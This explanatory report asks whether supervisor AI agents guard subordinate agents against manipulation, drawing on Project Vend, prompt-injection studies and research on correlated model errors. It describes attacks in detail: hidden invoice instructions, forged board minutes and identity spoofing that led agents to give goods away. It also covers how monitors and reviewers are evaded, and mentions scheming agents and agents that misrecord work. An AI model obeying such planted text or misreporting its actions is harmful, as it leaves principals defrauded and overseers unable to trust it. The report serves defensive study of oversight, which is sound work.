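# Do supervisor AI agents protect other AI agents from manipulation?

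## What is a supervisor agent, and how are agents manipulated?

A supervisor agent is an AI model with authority over another AI agent. It may direct the other agent's work, approve or block its actions, or flag them for a person to review. Companies use supervisor agents partly because people who must approve every step soon stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". A second model can read every request without tiring. But it is also a language model, and carefully chosen text can trick a language model, so two of them may not be harder to trick than one.

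### What an agent reads

An agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, for instance by running commands, browsing or spending money. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as receiving a broad goal from a person and breaking it into smaller tasks. The agent carries these out by calling tools or other agents, looks at the results and revises its plan, then repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping point. People check in far less often than the agent acts. The agent's principal is the person or organisation whose wishes it should follow, and a tool call is a command the agent uses to act, such as a click or a payment.

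A company might ask an agent to pay the month's invoices. The agent opens an invoice from a printing firm, reads the amount and the bank account, and issues a tool call that sends the money. The model's context is all the text it has as input at that moment: the developer's standing instructions, the accounts department's request, the agent's earlier notes, and the full invoice. The printing firm wrote part of that context, and so did anyone who altered the invoice before it reached the agent.

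Ordinary software can keep its commands separate from the text of such a document. A programmer who uses a database properly can guarantee that nothing a stranger types into a web form will ever run as a command. A language model has no such separation, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The model takes in one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the order to pay and the small print of the invoice are both just text to predict from.

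Developers try to restore this division with labels. Hidden tags mark each part of the context as the developer's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output, and developers train the model to give each its proper weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on these tags to identify the source of text. It wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since only the tags differed, the classifiers could learn nothing about style. It then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. They gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under tags that marked it as the user's. The model was evidently judging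 the source of the text by its style. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models do not obey every command they read. In one of the paper's tests, most models ignored plain planted commands at least 98% of the time. Ye and colleagues think this is largely because the models have learned to recognise familiar attacks, which helps less against unfamiliar ones. David C doubts that anyone will ever completely fix the underlying problem, and advises designers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that a stranger may talk into using its powers on the stranger's behalf.

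### Injection and social engineering

Manipulation means getting an agent to act against its principal's wishes through what people tell it or show it. Prompt injection is manipulation through instructions in text the agent processes. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of Google's protocol for payments by agents, distinguishes direct injection, where the user supplies the instructions, from indirect injection, where they arrive in outside material such as a document or another agent's message. A customer who tells a shop's chatbot to forget its script and answer in rhyme is attempting direct injection. David C's example of indirect injection is a job applicant who, without ever using the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview.

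Social engineering means deceiving an agent with a false story instead of giving it a command. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment with an AI shopkeeper, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive, and the shopkeeper accepted this without evidence. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

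An attacker can use an invoice to manipulate an agent with either a hidden instruction or a false claim. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes a normal-looking invoice with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. A more careful fraudster would leave out the instruction and add a polite note saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department knows. The note contains no command to detect, only a claim that could be true, because suppliers do change banks.

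In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two filters built to detect injections on 4,200 pairs of work emails they had written. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which either claimed that somebody had authorised the email assistant to act or made an ordinary request. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They received only the email, and nothing in an email can show whether the authorisation it mentions is real.

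Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw an informal impossibility argument from this. An attacker can always make a false claim that would make the harmful action proper if it were true, and a defender who refuses to act on such claims will also refuse when they are true. The argument is strongest when the agent cannot check the claim. A supervisor with access to the company's supplier records can judge an invoice much better than one that has only the invoice and the subordinate's account of it.

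### Kinds of supervisor

Supervisors come in several kinds. A subordinate agent, in all of them, is the agent that does the work.

| Supervisor | What it reads | What it can do | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The subordinate's reports and requests | Set goals, grant or refuse requests | During the work, in conversation |
| Action reviewer | One proposed tool call and part of the history behind it | Let the call run or block it | Just before the call runs |
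| Orchestrator | The overall task and the results that come back | Split up the task, assign the parts, combine the results | At each handover |
| Monitor | The log of what the subordinate did | Flag a problem | Afterwards |

Suppose the subordinate believes the false note about a new bank account on the printing firm's invoice. A manager, like the AI chief executive in Project Vend, learns of the change only if the subordinate mentions it. The subordinate says that the supplier has a new account and that finance knows, and asks permission to pay. The manager then hears the fraudster's story from its own subordinate, which may make it more convincing.

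An action reviewer sees the payment itself, including the amount and the account number. What else it sees depends on its design. The reviewer in Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The one in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, for the programming agent Codex, also gets tool outputs. Not every action reaches a reviewer. Codex works inside a sandbox, a fixed limit that ordinary software enforces and no argument can change, and its reviewer judges only requests to go beyond that limit. If the company had let its invoice agent make small payments without review, a fraudster could avoid the reviewer by keeping each payment small.

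An orchestrator assigns work to several agents. *GreyZone* (2026) tests a banking assistant in which a supervisor routes each request to an agent for accounts, transactions or payments. In the test, an attacker plants a note in an invoice to redirect the money. The payment agent opens the invoice, so the supervisor may never read the note. This protects the supervisor from the note's influence, but also gives it little reason to be suspicious when the payment agent reports that it has paid the bill.

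A monitor reads the log afterwards. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that grade recorded runs and safeguards that step in while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example of grading recorded runs, in which a model reviewed sessions that a safety system had flagged and scored each for how much harm the agent did and how clearly the user had asked for it. In the invoice case, a monitor comes too late to stop the payment, but it can detect a pattern that no single payment would reveal, such as three suppliers moving to the same new account in one week.

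### Routes of attack

In the invoice example so far, an outsider fools the subordinate and the supervisor has to notice. Supervisors exist to handle this case, and they have an advantage if they never see the false text, because it then can't make the payment to a strange account look less strange to them.

The subordinate can also mislead the supervisor. A fooled agent has not detected the manipulation, so it will argue fluently for the payment as if it were legitimate. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its reviewer reads because the agent might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. An agent that an attacker controls outright, or that has aims of its own, could mislead the supervisor on purpose.

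The outsider can also manipulate the supervisor directly. Some managers take messages from customers or staff, as the one in Project Vend did, and a reviewer that reads tool outputs also reads any text a stranger has planted in them. This kind of attack isn't possible when the agent works alone. A fraudster who convinces a manager that the printing firm has changed banks may get the payment made on the manager's authority, even though the subordinate would have refused it on its own.

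A supervisor may also watch for agents that pursue their own goals, which is a different problem from manipulation. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is too eager to finish the task, it makes an honest mistake, someone has injected instructions, or it has a goal that its makers did not intend. A reviewer can block the harmful action in all four cases without knowing the cause. But an agent that hides its intentions can choose actions that look innocent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, say that OpenAI's reviewer does not protect against a scheming model, which might also do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks actions. Good results against manipulation by outsiders are therefore weak evidence that a supervisor can stop an agent with its own goals.

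### Counting failures

Suppose the company tests its invoice agent on 100 doctored invoices and 400 honest ones. Working alone, the agent sends money to the fraudster in 20 of the 100 doctored cases, spots the trick in the other 80 and pays nothing. Its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that end in the harmful action, is 20%. The company then adds an action reviewer, which blocks 15 of the 20 harmful payments and lets 5 through. The reviewer's miss rate, the share of harmful actions it lets through, is 5 out of 20, or 25%. It also blocks 8 of the 400 honest payments, a false-alarm rate of 2%. With the reviewer in place, 5 attacks in 100 succeed:

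attack success rate with supervisor = attack success rate alone × miss rate = 20% × 25% = 5%

This multiplication assumes that the agent gets one try. Many reviewers send a refusal back so that the agent can look for a safer way, and Anthropic stops the agent only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. If a fooled agent tried the payment three times, and each attempt had an independent 25% chance of being approved, the chance of at least one approval would be 58% (1 − 0.75³), and the attack success rate would be nearly 12%. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer that refuses a payment once will probably refuse it again. The multiplication also leaves out attacks on the supervisor. If the supervisor can order payments, an attacker could trick it into paying some of the 80 invoices that the agent had rejected, and the pair could do worse than the agent alone.

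False alarms deserve as much attention as misses because real attacks are rare. If 8 of 10,000 payments were fraudulent, the reviewer in the example would stop 6 of them, along with about 200 honest payments. A company can make the reviewer more lenient to reduce false alarms, but the reviewer would then miss more frauds.

Measuring whether a supervisor adds security requires running the same agent against the same attacks with and without the supervisor, then comparing the attack success rates. A low miss rate alone is not enough, because a supervisor might catch 95% of a list of harmful actions that the agent would never have taken anyway, yet miss most of the ones that attackers can trick it into taking. The comparison also needs to count how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, since a supervisor that blocks everything would also stop every attack.

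In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of roughly this form, which it had commissioned from the security firm Trajectory Labs. The test put several models through 72 indirect injection scenarios, ten times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03% of the attacks with full access and no reviewer, and for 5.83% with Auto-review. The drop is large, but the reviewer may not account for all of it, because full access also removes the sandbox. Anthropic's newest models fell for an average of 0.09% with no reviewer and for none with one, so there was almost nothing for a supervisor to prevent. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model. Adaptive attacks, which are revised against the particular defence they have to beat, would be a harder test of either reviewer.

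## What happened when an AI manager oversaw an AI shopkeeper?

Project Vend put an AI agent in charge of a real shop, later gave it an AI manager, and let office workers try to cheat them both. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Nobody counted the attacks, as researchers would in a security test, but the shop traded for months, and a customer who failed to trick it one day could come back the next with a better story.

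### The shopkeeper alone

In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

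Staff began testing Claudius at once. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much easier to persuade about money. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and its largest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and said it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

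Andon Labs saw the same weakness across the seven vending machines it was running by that August. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent that sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The company found that it partly helped when a staff member or a friendly customer reminded an agent to make a profit and asked whether its plans were feasible, which an AI manager could do all day.

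### The chief executive

Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, that Claudius tended to say yes when people asked for free things. For the second phase, Andon therefore made a second agent to keep track of Claudius, and prompted the new agent very strongly to put profit first.

Customers nearly took control of the manager's job before the new agent started. Claudius organised a vote on the manager's name, and according to Petersson, one participant convinced it that Tim Cook had pledged the vote of every Apple employee, which gave one suggestion 164,000 votes. Another participant turned the question of what to call the chief executive into one of who it should be, and Claudius announced that a human member of staff had won the job. The people running the project had to take the job back. If an attacker can persuade a subordinate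 that somebody else is now its supervisor, the real supervisor's judgement no longer matters.

The job finally went to an agent called Seymour Cash. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius reported back in their shared Slack channel. Seymour's rules required its approval for every financial decision and a margin of at least 50% on every price.

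Anthropic reported the results in December 2025. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Seymour refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to go easy on a customer, but granted about eight times as many, or roughly eight in every nine. Seymour was far less strict than Andon had intended, although the approval rate isn't an error rate, because some of those customers presumably deserved leniency.

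Axel Backlund, Andon's other founder, described to Latent Space how the approvals happened. Seymour, the manager, would begin by insisting on margins. Claudius would answer that the customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to make an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two agents held the same view of whatever they were discussing. The customer never had to persuade Seymour directly, because Claudius passed on the customer's story and argued for the discount.

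The fall in discounts is also less impressive than it looks, because refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those cost the shop the whole price of an item. Anthropic gives no dollar amounts, but a hypothetical example shows the problem. Suppose the shop used to give 100 discounts worth $3 each and 20 refunds worth $15 each, at a total cost of $600. With a fifth as many discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give away $60 in discounts and $900 in refunds, which is $360 more than before.

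Seymour also missed problems that had nothing to do with sympathy. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem with it, and Seymour called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions. Seymour cancelled the deal only after a staff member told the agents that a 1958 US law bans this kind of contract.

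The agents could make each other worse when left alone together. Anthropic staff sometimes found that the pair had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence", though more forceful prompting eventually stopped Seymour's all-night conversations. Andon Labs had noticed something similar in a deployment where an AI chief executive oversaw two operations agents. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent promised a proposal within two hours, and the chief executive replied that the idea would transform the "empire". In extreme cases, such escalation left agents so convinced of an emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently.

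Anthropic concluded that the manager, Seymour, "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance". The shop began to make money, but possibly in spite of Seymour. Anthropic thinks Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. If so, this was a correlated failure.

### The newsroom test

By then Anthropic's staff were getting bored with tricking the shop, so the company gave both versions of it to a newsroom. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described what happened in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

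The first version had no manager and started well. While only a handful of colleagues could talk to it, Claudius refused to buy a PlayStation "under any conditions" and turned down requests for cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a two-hour event where everything would be free. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, gave them away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

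After a week, Stern switched to the second version, which used a newer model and put Seymour in charge. Seymour cancelled the free promotion, and for a while Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts and special requests.

Long then came back with forged documents. One purported to show that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. Another was a set of minutes in which a board of people from the Slack channel suspended Seymour's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales.

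Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt to usurp the chief executive's authority. Seymour's first answer was sensible too. It told Claudius to make Long get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on the record, to expose the minutes publicly if she couldn't, and to accept no orders based on them in the meantime. "My CEO authority stands until proven otherwise," it wrote. But after the two agents discussed the matter further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

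The Wall Street Journal covers the reversal in a single sentence, so it is unclear whether somebody supplied a false confirmation or the agents persuaded each other without one. The check was weak in either case. The four colleagues Seymour named to confirm the meeting included a Rob and a Joanna, presumably Barry, who had already tricked the first version, and Stern, who was running the test. Seymour was therefore relying on participants in the test for confirmation. Nothing enforced its demand either, because the demand was only a message in the conversation and later messages could outweigh it.

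Claudius, the subordinate, detected the fraud before Seymour, its supervisor, gave in to it. Long's forgery also targeted Seymour's authority, which did not exist when Claudius worked alone.

### Why the manager gave in

Anthropic and Andon Labs told The Wall Street Journal that Claudius might have broken down because its context filled up. As instructions, conversations and history accumulate, a model can lose track of its goals and rules. This is conjecture about the newsroom, but Andon Labs' founders had some basis for it. Backlund told Latent Space that the main lesson of their earlier simulated vending business was that models broke down when their contexts were very full. A full context is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Claudius still recognised the forged minutes when they arrived.

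Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that the model in the shop had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. It is unclear whether the missing guardrails would have kept Seymour in its job, because they may have little to do with board minutes.

The third explanation is training. Anthropic speculated after the first phase, and still only suspected after the second, that a model trained to be a helpful assistant gives in too readily to the people it talks to. Petersson gave Latent Space a similar hypothesis that also covers the manager. He thinks an agent remains a helpful assistant underneath, however hard developers prompt it to be a ruthless executive. When two such agents talk for hours, he suggests, their contexts increasingly consist of each other's words, and both drift back to acting like helpful assistants.

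Petersson's account fits the most facts, including the exceptions for customers and the all-night conversations. It also predicts that a manager would resist its subordinate better if the two talked less, which an experimenter could test by ending their discussion after the first refusal. Neither company has described such a test, so the only evidence for the account so far is that it fits the facts.

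### What else changed

The newsroom test can't show what difference a manager made, because the two versions also differed in too many other ways.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Manager | None | Seymour Cash |
| Purchases | A person approved each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 alone |
| Attackers | New to the shop | A week's practice |
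| Outcome | All prices at zero | Everything free |

If the newer model and the manager had any effect, they should have made the second version harder to cheat. The journalists' experience made it easier, and the extra spending power gave them more to gain. Both versions ended up giving goods away, but nobody can say how much each change contributed.

The figures from Anthropic's own offices have the same problem. Between the phases, the company upgraded the model twice, rewrote the prompts, added tools, opened shops in New York and London, and brought in another agent to design T-shirts and other merchandise. Anthropic says the phases were not clearly separated because it kept changing the system throughout. It credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts, and says it also helped that staff had grown tired of asking for them. Any of these could account for part of the 80% fall.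 The experiment had no control group in which the improved Claudius served the same customers without Seymour above it. In the newsroom, that version might have recognised that the minutes were forged and kept charging, or it might equally have given in, as its predecessor did.

Anthropic also added no special defences against manipulation in either phase. Seymour was an ordinary model instructed to pursue profit, and nobody had trained it to detect fraud or given it a secure way to find out who was on the board. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well a purpose-built supervisor would do, but it does show that a fraud can remain a danger after a supervisor has been told about it.

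### The manager and the checklist

Anthropic gives more credit to a procedural change, writing that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters". In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date, without checking either. In the second, its prompts required it to look up both before replying. Prices rose and quoted waits got longer, but both were now realistic. The stock system also showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could collect payment through a link before ordering anything.

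The difference is probably due to where the information came from. A customer's sad story doesn't change a supplier's price, so looking up the price adds a fact to the context that the customer doesn't control. In the exchanges Backlund describes, Seymour was judging the customer on Claudius's account of the customer, so it gave a second opinion on the same evidence. The manager here seems to have had too much of its subordinate's advocacy and too little other information.

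Anthropic found that the second phase made Claudius much better at honest business, but its eagerness to please still made it easy to cheat for staff who tried. Checking a wholesaler's price list doesn't expose forged minutes. The procedures were also only prompts, so a customer could in principle have argued Claudius out of following them.

Human approval of purchases stopped at least one serious fraud, but it protects an agent only when the approver is willing to refuse. Slack users at one of Andon's sites noticed that its agent could see only people's names. Someone made a profile identical to an Andon employee's and convinced the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs says no order went out because a person still had to complete the final purchase. In the newsroom, Stern had to approve the first version's purchases, but the PlayStation still arrived, presumably because she wanted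 to see what would happen.

Andon had also set up separate agents to monitor the shopkeepers' messages and report obvious misbehaviour as it happened. To save money, Andon showed them only a short stretch of messages at a time, and it says they often lacked the context to tell whether an agent was telling the truth. To compensate, a second model later reviewed longer stretches of the record.

### Later AI managers

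Seymour stayed on as manager, and newer models have made the partnership work better. Backlund told Latent Space that the two agents had divided the work, with Seymour running new projects such as a mystery box and Claudius handling daily requests. Claudius had also become more capable and less likely to quote prices that were too low, so it needed less restraining.

Seymour's authority over Claudius remained weak. Backlund described a recent purchase in which Seymour ordered Claudius to step away and let Seymour do the buying. Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until after it had paid. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders. This looks like an accident of timing, and Andon Labs had reported in 2025 that it had never seen an operations agent try to overrule or sidestep the chief executive. Still, the incident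 shows that a manager's order sent as a message, unlike an action reviewer's block, has no effect until the subordinate reads it.

During 2026 Andon moved on to bigger businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes shops and cafés in which a lead agent acts as a "mechanical CEO" over other agents that handle buying, logistics and messages to customers. Public accounts of these ventures mostly concern the AI manager's dealings with human staff, and they raise a more basic doubt about whether a manager can keep track of its own rules. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, closed it at weekends and said the team needed a break, although it had scheduled people to work. It had stopped using its scheduling tool and lost track of the plan. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna dismissed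 an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) highlights an incident at Andon's Stockholm café, where the AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas had to explain why its plan to cook them in a high-speed oven was a bad one.

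None of these ventures has repeated the newsroom test with and without a manager. Backlund concedes that Andon has explored the choice of set-up "too little" and says its intuition about managers comes from older models.

The closest repeat of this test was a trial at Fortune magazine, where about 25 editors and reporters tried to break an Andon purchasing agent called Vendo. One used Claude to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior colleagues and presented a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it. Vendo did worse at handling dozens of orders at once, and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. Lichtenberg mentions no manager above Vendo, so it probably withstood a trick so similar to the one that unseated Seymour because the model had improved. But the letter was a single attempt, while Long had spent weeks trying to manipulate the earlier shop.

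## Does a supervisor share the weaknesses of the agent it supervises?

Anthropic suspected that Seymour Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents ran on the same model. Of the manipulation that gets past an agent, a supervisor would catch all of it if the two shared no blind spots and none of it if they shared them all. Real supervisors share some of the agent's blind spots, and a short calculation shows how much the amount of overlap matters.

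### The formula for two checks

The earlier invoice example multiplied the agent's attack success rate by its reviewer's miss rate. That calculation is correct only if the miss rate comes from the attacks that fooled the agent:

chance of harm = chance that the attack fools the agent × chance that the supervisor approves, given that the attack fooled the agent

Suppose a company tests an agent and its supervisor separately on the same 1,000 attacks, and each falls for 100 of them. If their failures are independent, the supervisor misses 10% of the 100 attacks that fool the agent, just as it misses 10% of the rest. Ten of the 1,000 attacks get past both, so the chance of harm is 10% × 10% = 1%.

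But the supervisor might miss 60 of the 100 attacks that fool the agent and 40 of the other 900. Its miss rate over all 1,000 attacks is still 10%, but 60 attacks now get through, so the chance of harm is 10% × 60% = 6%. The company can't tell these cases apart by testing the supervisor on its own. The two separate figures of 10% show only that the combined risk is between zero and 10%.

Even without a common quirk, 6% of attacks can get past both models if some attacks are more convincing than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attacks are convincing and fool each model 77% of the time, while the other 900 are crude and fool each model 2.6% of the time. Suppose also that the two models' errors on any particular attack are independent. Each model then falls for about 77 convincing attacks and 23 crude ones, or 100 in total, as before. But most of the attacks that fool the agent are convincing,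 and the supervisor misses 77% of those too, so about 60 attacks get past both.

An attacker has no reason to keep sending crude attacks. Anyone who tests attacks on the agent, or on a copy of it, and keeps the ones that work will collect the attacks that the supervisor misses 60% of the time, even without knowing about the supervisor. If the attacker learns to send only convincing attacks, 59% of them succeed (0.77 × 0.77). Multiplying 10% by 10% is reasonable for random faults but not for fraud, because fraudsters choose their attempts.

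### Why the weaknesses might carry over

The argument that a supervisor shares the agent's weaknesses has three premises. First, many supervisors are the same model as the agent with different instructions, and even models from rival developers learn from much of the same text. Second, developers train nearly all models to be helpful, and people exploit that helpfulness to manipulate agents. Third, a supervisor that reads the same email as the agent sees the same false story. If these premises are true, whatever fools the agent will probably fool its supervisor.

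A defender of supervisors can answer each point, though some of the answers have held up better than others. The company can pick a different model for the supervisor. The supervisor has a narrower task than the agent and no job of its own to finish, so it has less reason to say yes in order to be helpful. It can start from a fresh context, without the long conversation that came before Seymour gave in, and the company can keep the false story out of what the supervisor reads.

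### A narrower task and a fresh context

An agent with forty invoices to pay has a reason to believe a printing firm's note about its new bank account, because believing it helps the agent get through the task. A reviewer that only checks whether the payment follows the rules lacks that reason, since it does its job equally well by refusing. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly narrow supervisor, which checks an agent's plans against the user's chosen rules before the plans run. It cut scores for harmful behaviour by up to 98.3% on standard sets of harmful requests, but nobody in those tests tried to manipulate the supervisor. Plainly harmful plans are also easier to catch than a payment to a fraudster, which looks like any other payment.

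Arguments can still sway a supervisor that has no job to finish, as Seymour's exceptions for customers suggest. *Persuade Me If You Can* (2025) found more generally that agents allowed to justify their actions often persuade a monitor to approve actions that its policy forbids.

The evidence for a fresh context is better. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models judge an action more kindly when it appears to be their own. In one condition, the user presented the action in a new conversation for the model to rate. In others, the model rated the action in the conversation where it had just produced it, either in the same reply or a later one.

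On a set of real software problems, models in a new conversation separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). When they rated code they had just written, the score fell to 0.92 if the rating came in a later reply and 0.89 if it came in the same reply. Most of the drop came from rating broken code too highly. Khullar and colleagues also planted unsafe suggestions in the comments of some programs and kept the patches in which a model had followed them. In one setting, reviewing such a patch in the original conversation made a model five times as likely to approve it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the conversation where the leak happened.

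Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not produce this bias, and letting it reason more did not reliably remove it. The bias was much weaker for actions by another model or a person. Developers who test a reviewer on a fixed collection of recorded actions will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own actions.

Starting a new conversation with the same model is enough to remedy this. OpenAI's Auto-review goes further by using a separate agent, as Trębacz and colleagues explain. But a fresh context only restores the model's ordinary judgement. If the printing firm's note would fool the model on first reading, it will fool the reviewer too.

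### A supervisor from another developer

The obvious next step is to buy the supervisor from somebody else. How much this helps depends on how differently the developers' models fail.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Excluding questions that either model got right matters because two accurate models will agree on most of those even if they have nothing else in common. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

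Sharing a developer explained very little of this agreement. After allowing for the models' accuracy, having the same developer raised the rate of matching errors by 2.2 percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and 6.6 on the other. Accuracy had a larger effect on the Stanford leaderboard, where the regression predicts about 13.5 points more agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. The equivalent figure for the other leaderboard is 5 points. Models from different companies may also be the same model under different names. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

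They also had some models grade other models' answers. The grader consistently overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too. A supervisor would fail in the same way if it approved an agent's mistake because it shared the agent's false belief.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. In its simplest form, the measure is:

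(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the example of the 1,000 attacks, two independent models with 10% miss rates would agree on 82% of them, because both would be right on 81% and wrong on 1%. If they miss 6% of the attacks together, they agree on 92%, and the measure is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. Independent models score 0 and models that always fail together score 1. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each answer.

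With this measure, Goel and colleagues tested whether models acting as judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is justified, because models similar to a good judge tend to be good. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

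Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. If that trend has continued, the mistakes of two of today's best models from rival companies overlap more than those of two mediocre models did in 2025. But the models in both studies were far weaker than today's, and most of the evidence comes from exam questions that were not designed to deceive them.

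In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) swapped one model for another in a working system, which neither of the previous studies did. Their test ran over 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and they changed only the second agent's model. Ordinary software scored both agents against fixed rules, so no model's judgement could affect the results. The first agent failed in 38% to 39% of tasks.

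| Second agent's model | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | Second fails when first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 92% |
| Different, same developer | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 97% |
| Different developer | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 87% |

The replacement from the same developer looks worst only because it was a weaker model that failed more often at everything. Odds ratios correct for this. With identical models, the odds that the second agent failed were 784 times as high when the first had failed as when it had succeeded. The ratio was about 131 with a different model from the same developer and about 107 with another developer's model. Changing the model clearly lowered the ratio, but the further drop from changing the developer was too small to distinguish from noise. Even in the best pairing, the second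 agent failed in 87% of the cases where the first had failed.

The 87% comes from a test in which the second agent continued the first agent's work, so a bad handover could spoil its input. Neither agent was under attack, so the figure is not an estimate for a supervisor. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that different models overlapped less in two other arrangements, where the agents worked separately. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the handover, although the exact figures do.

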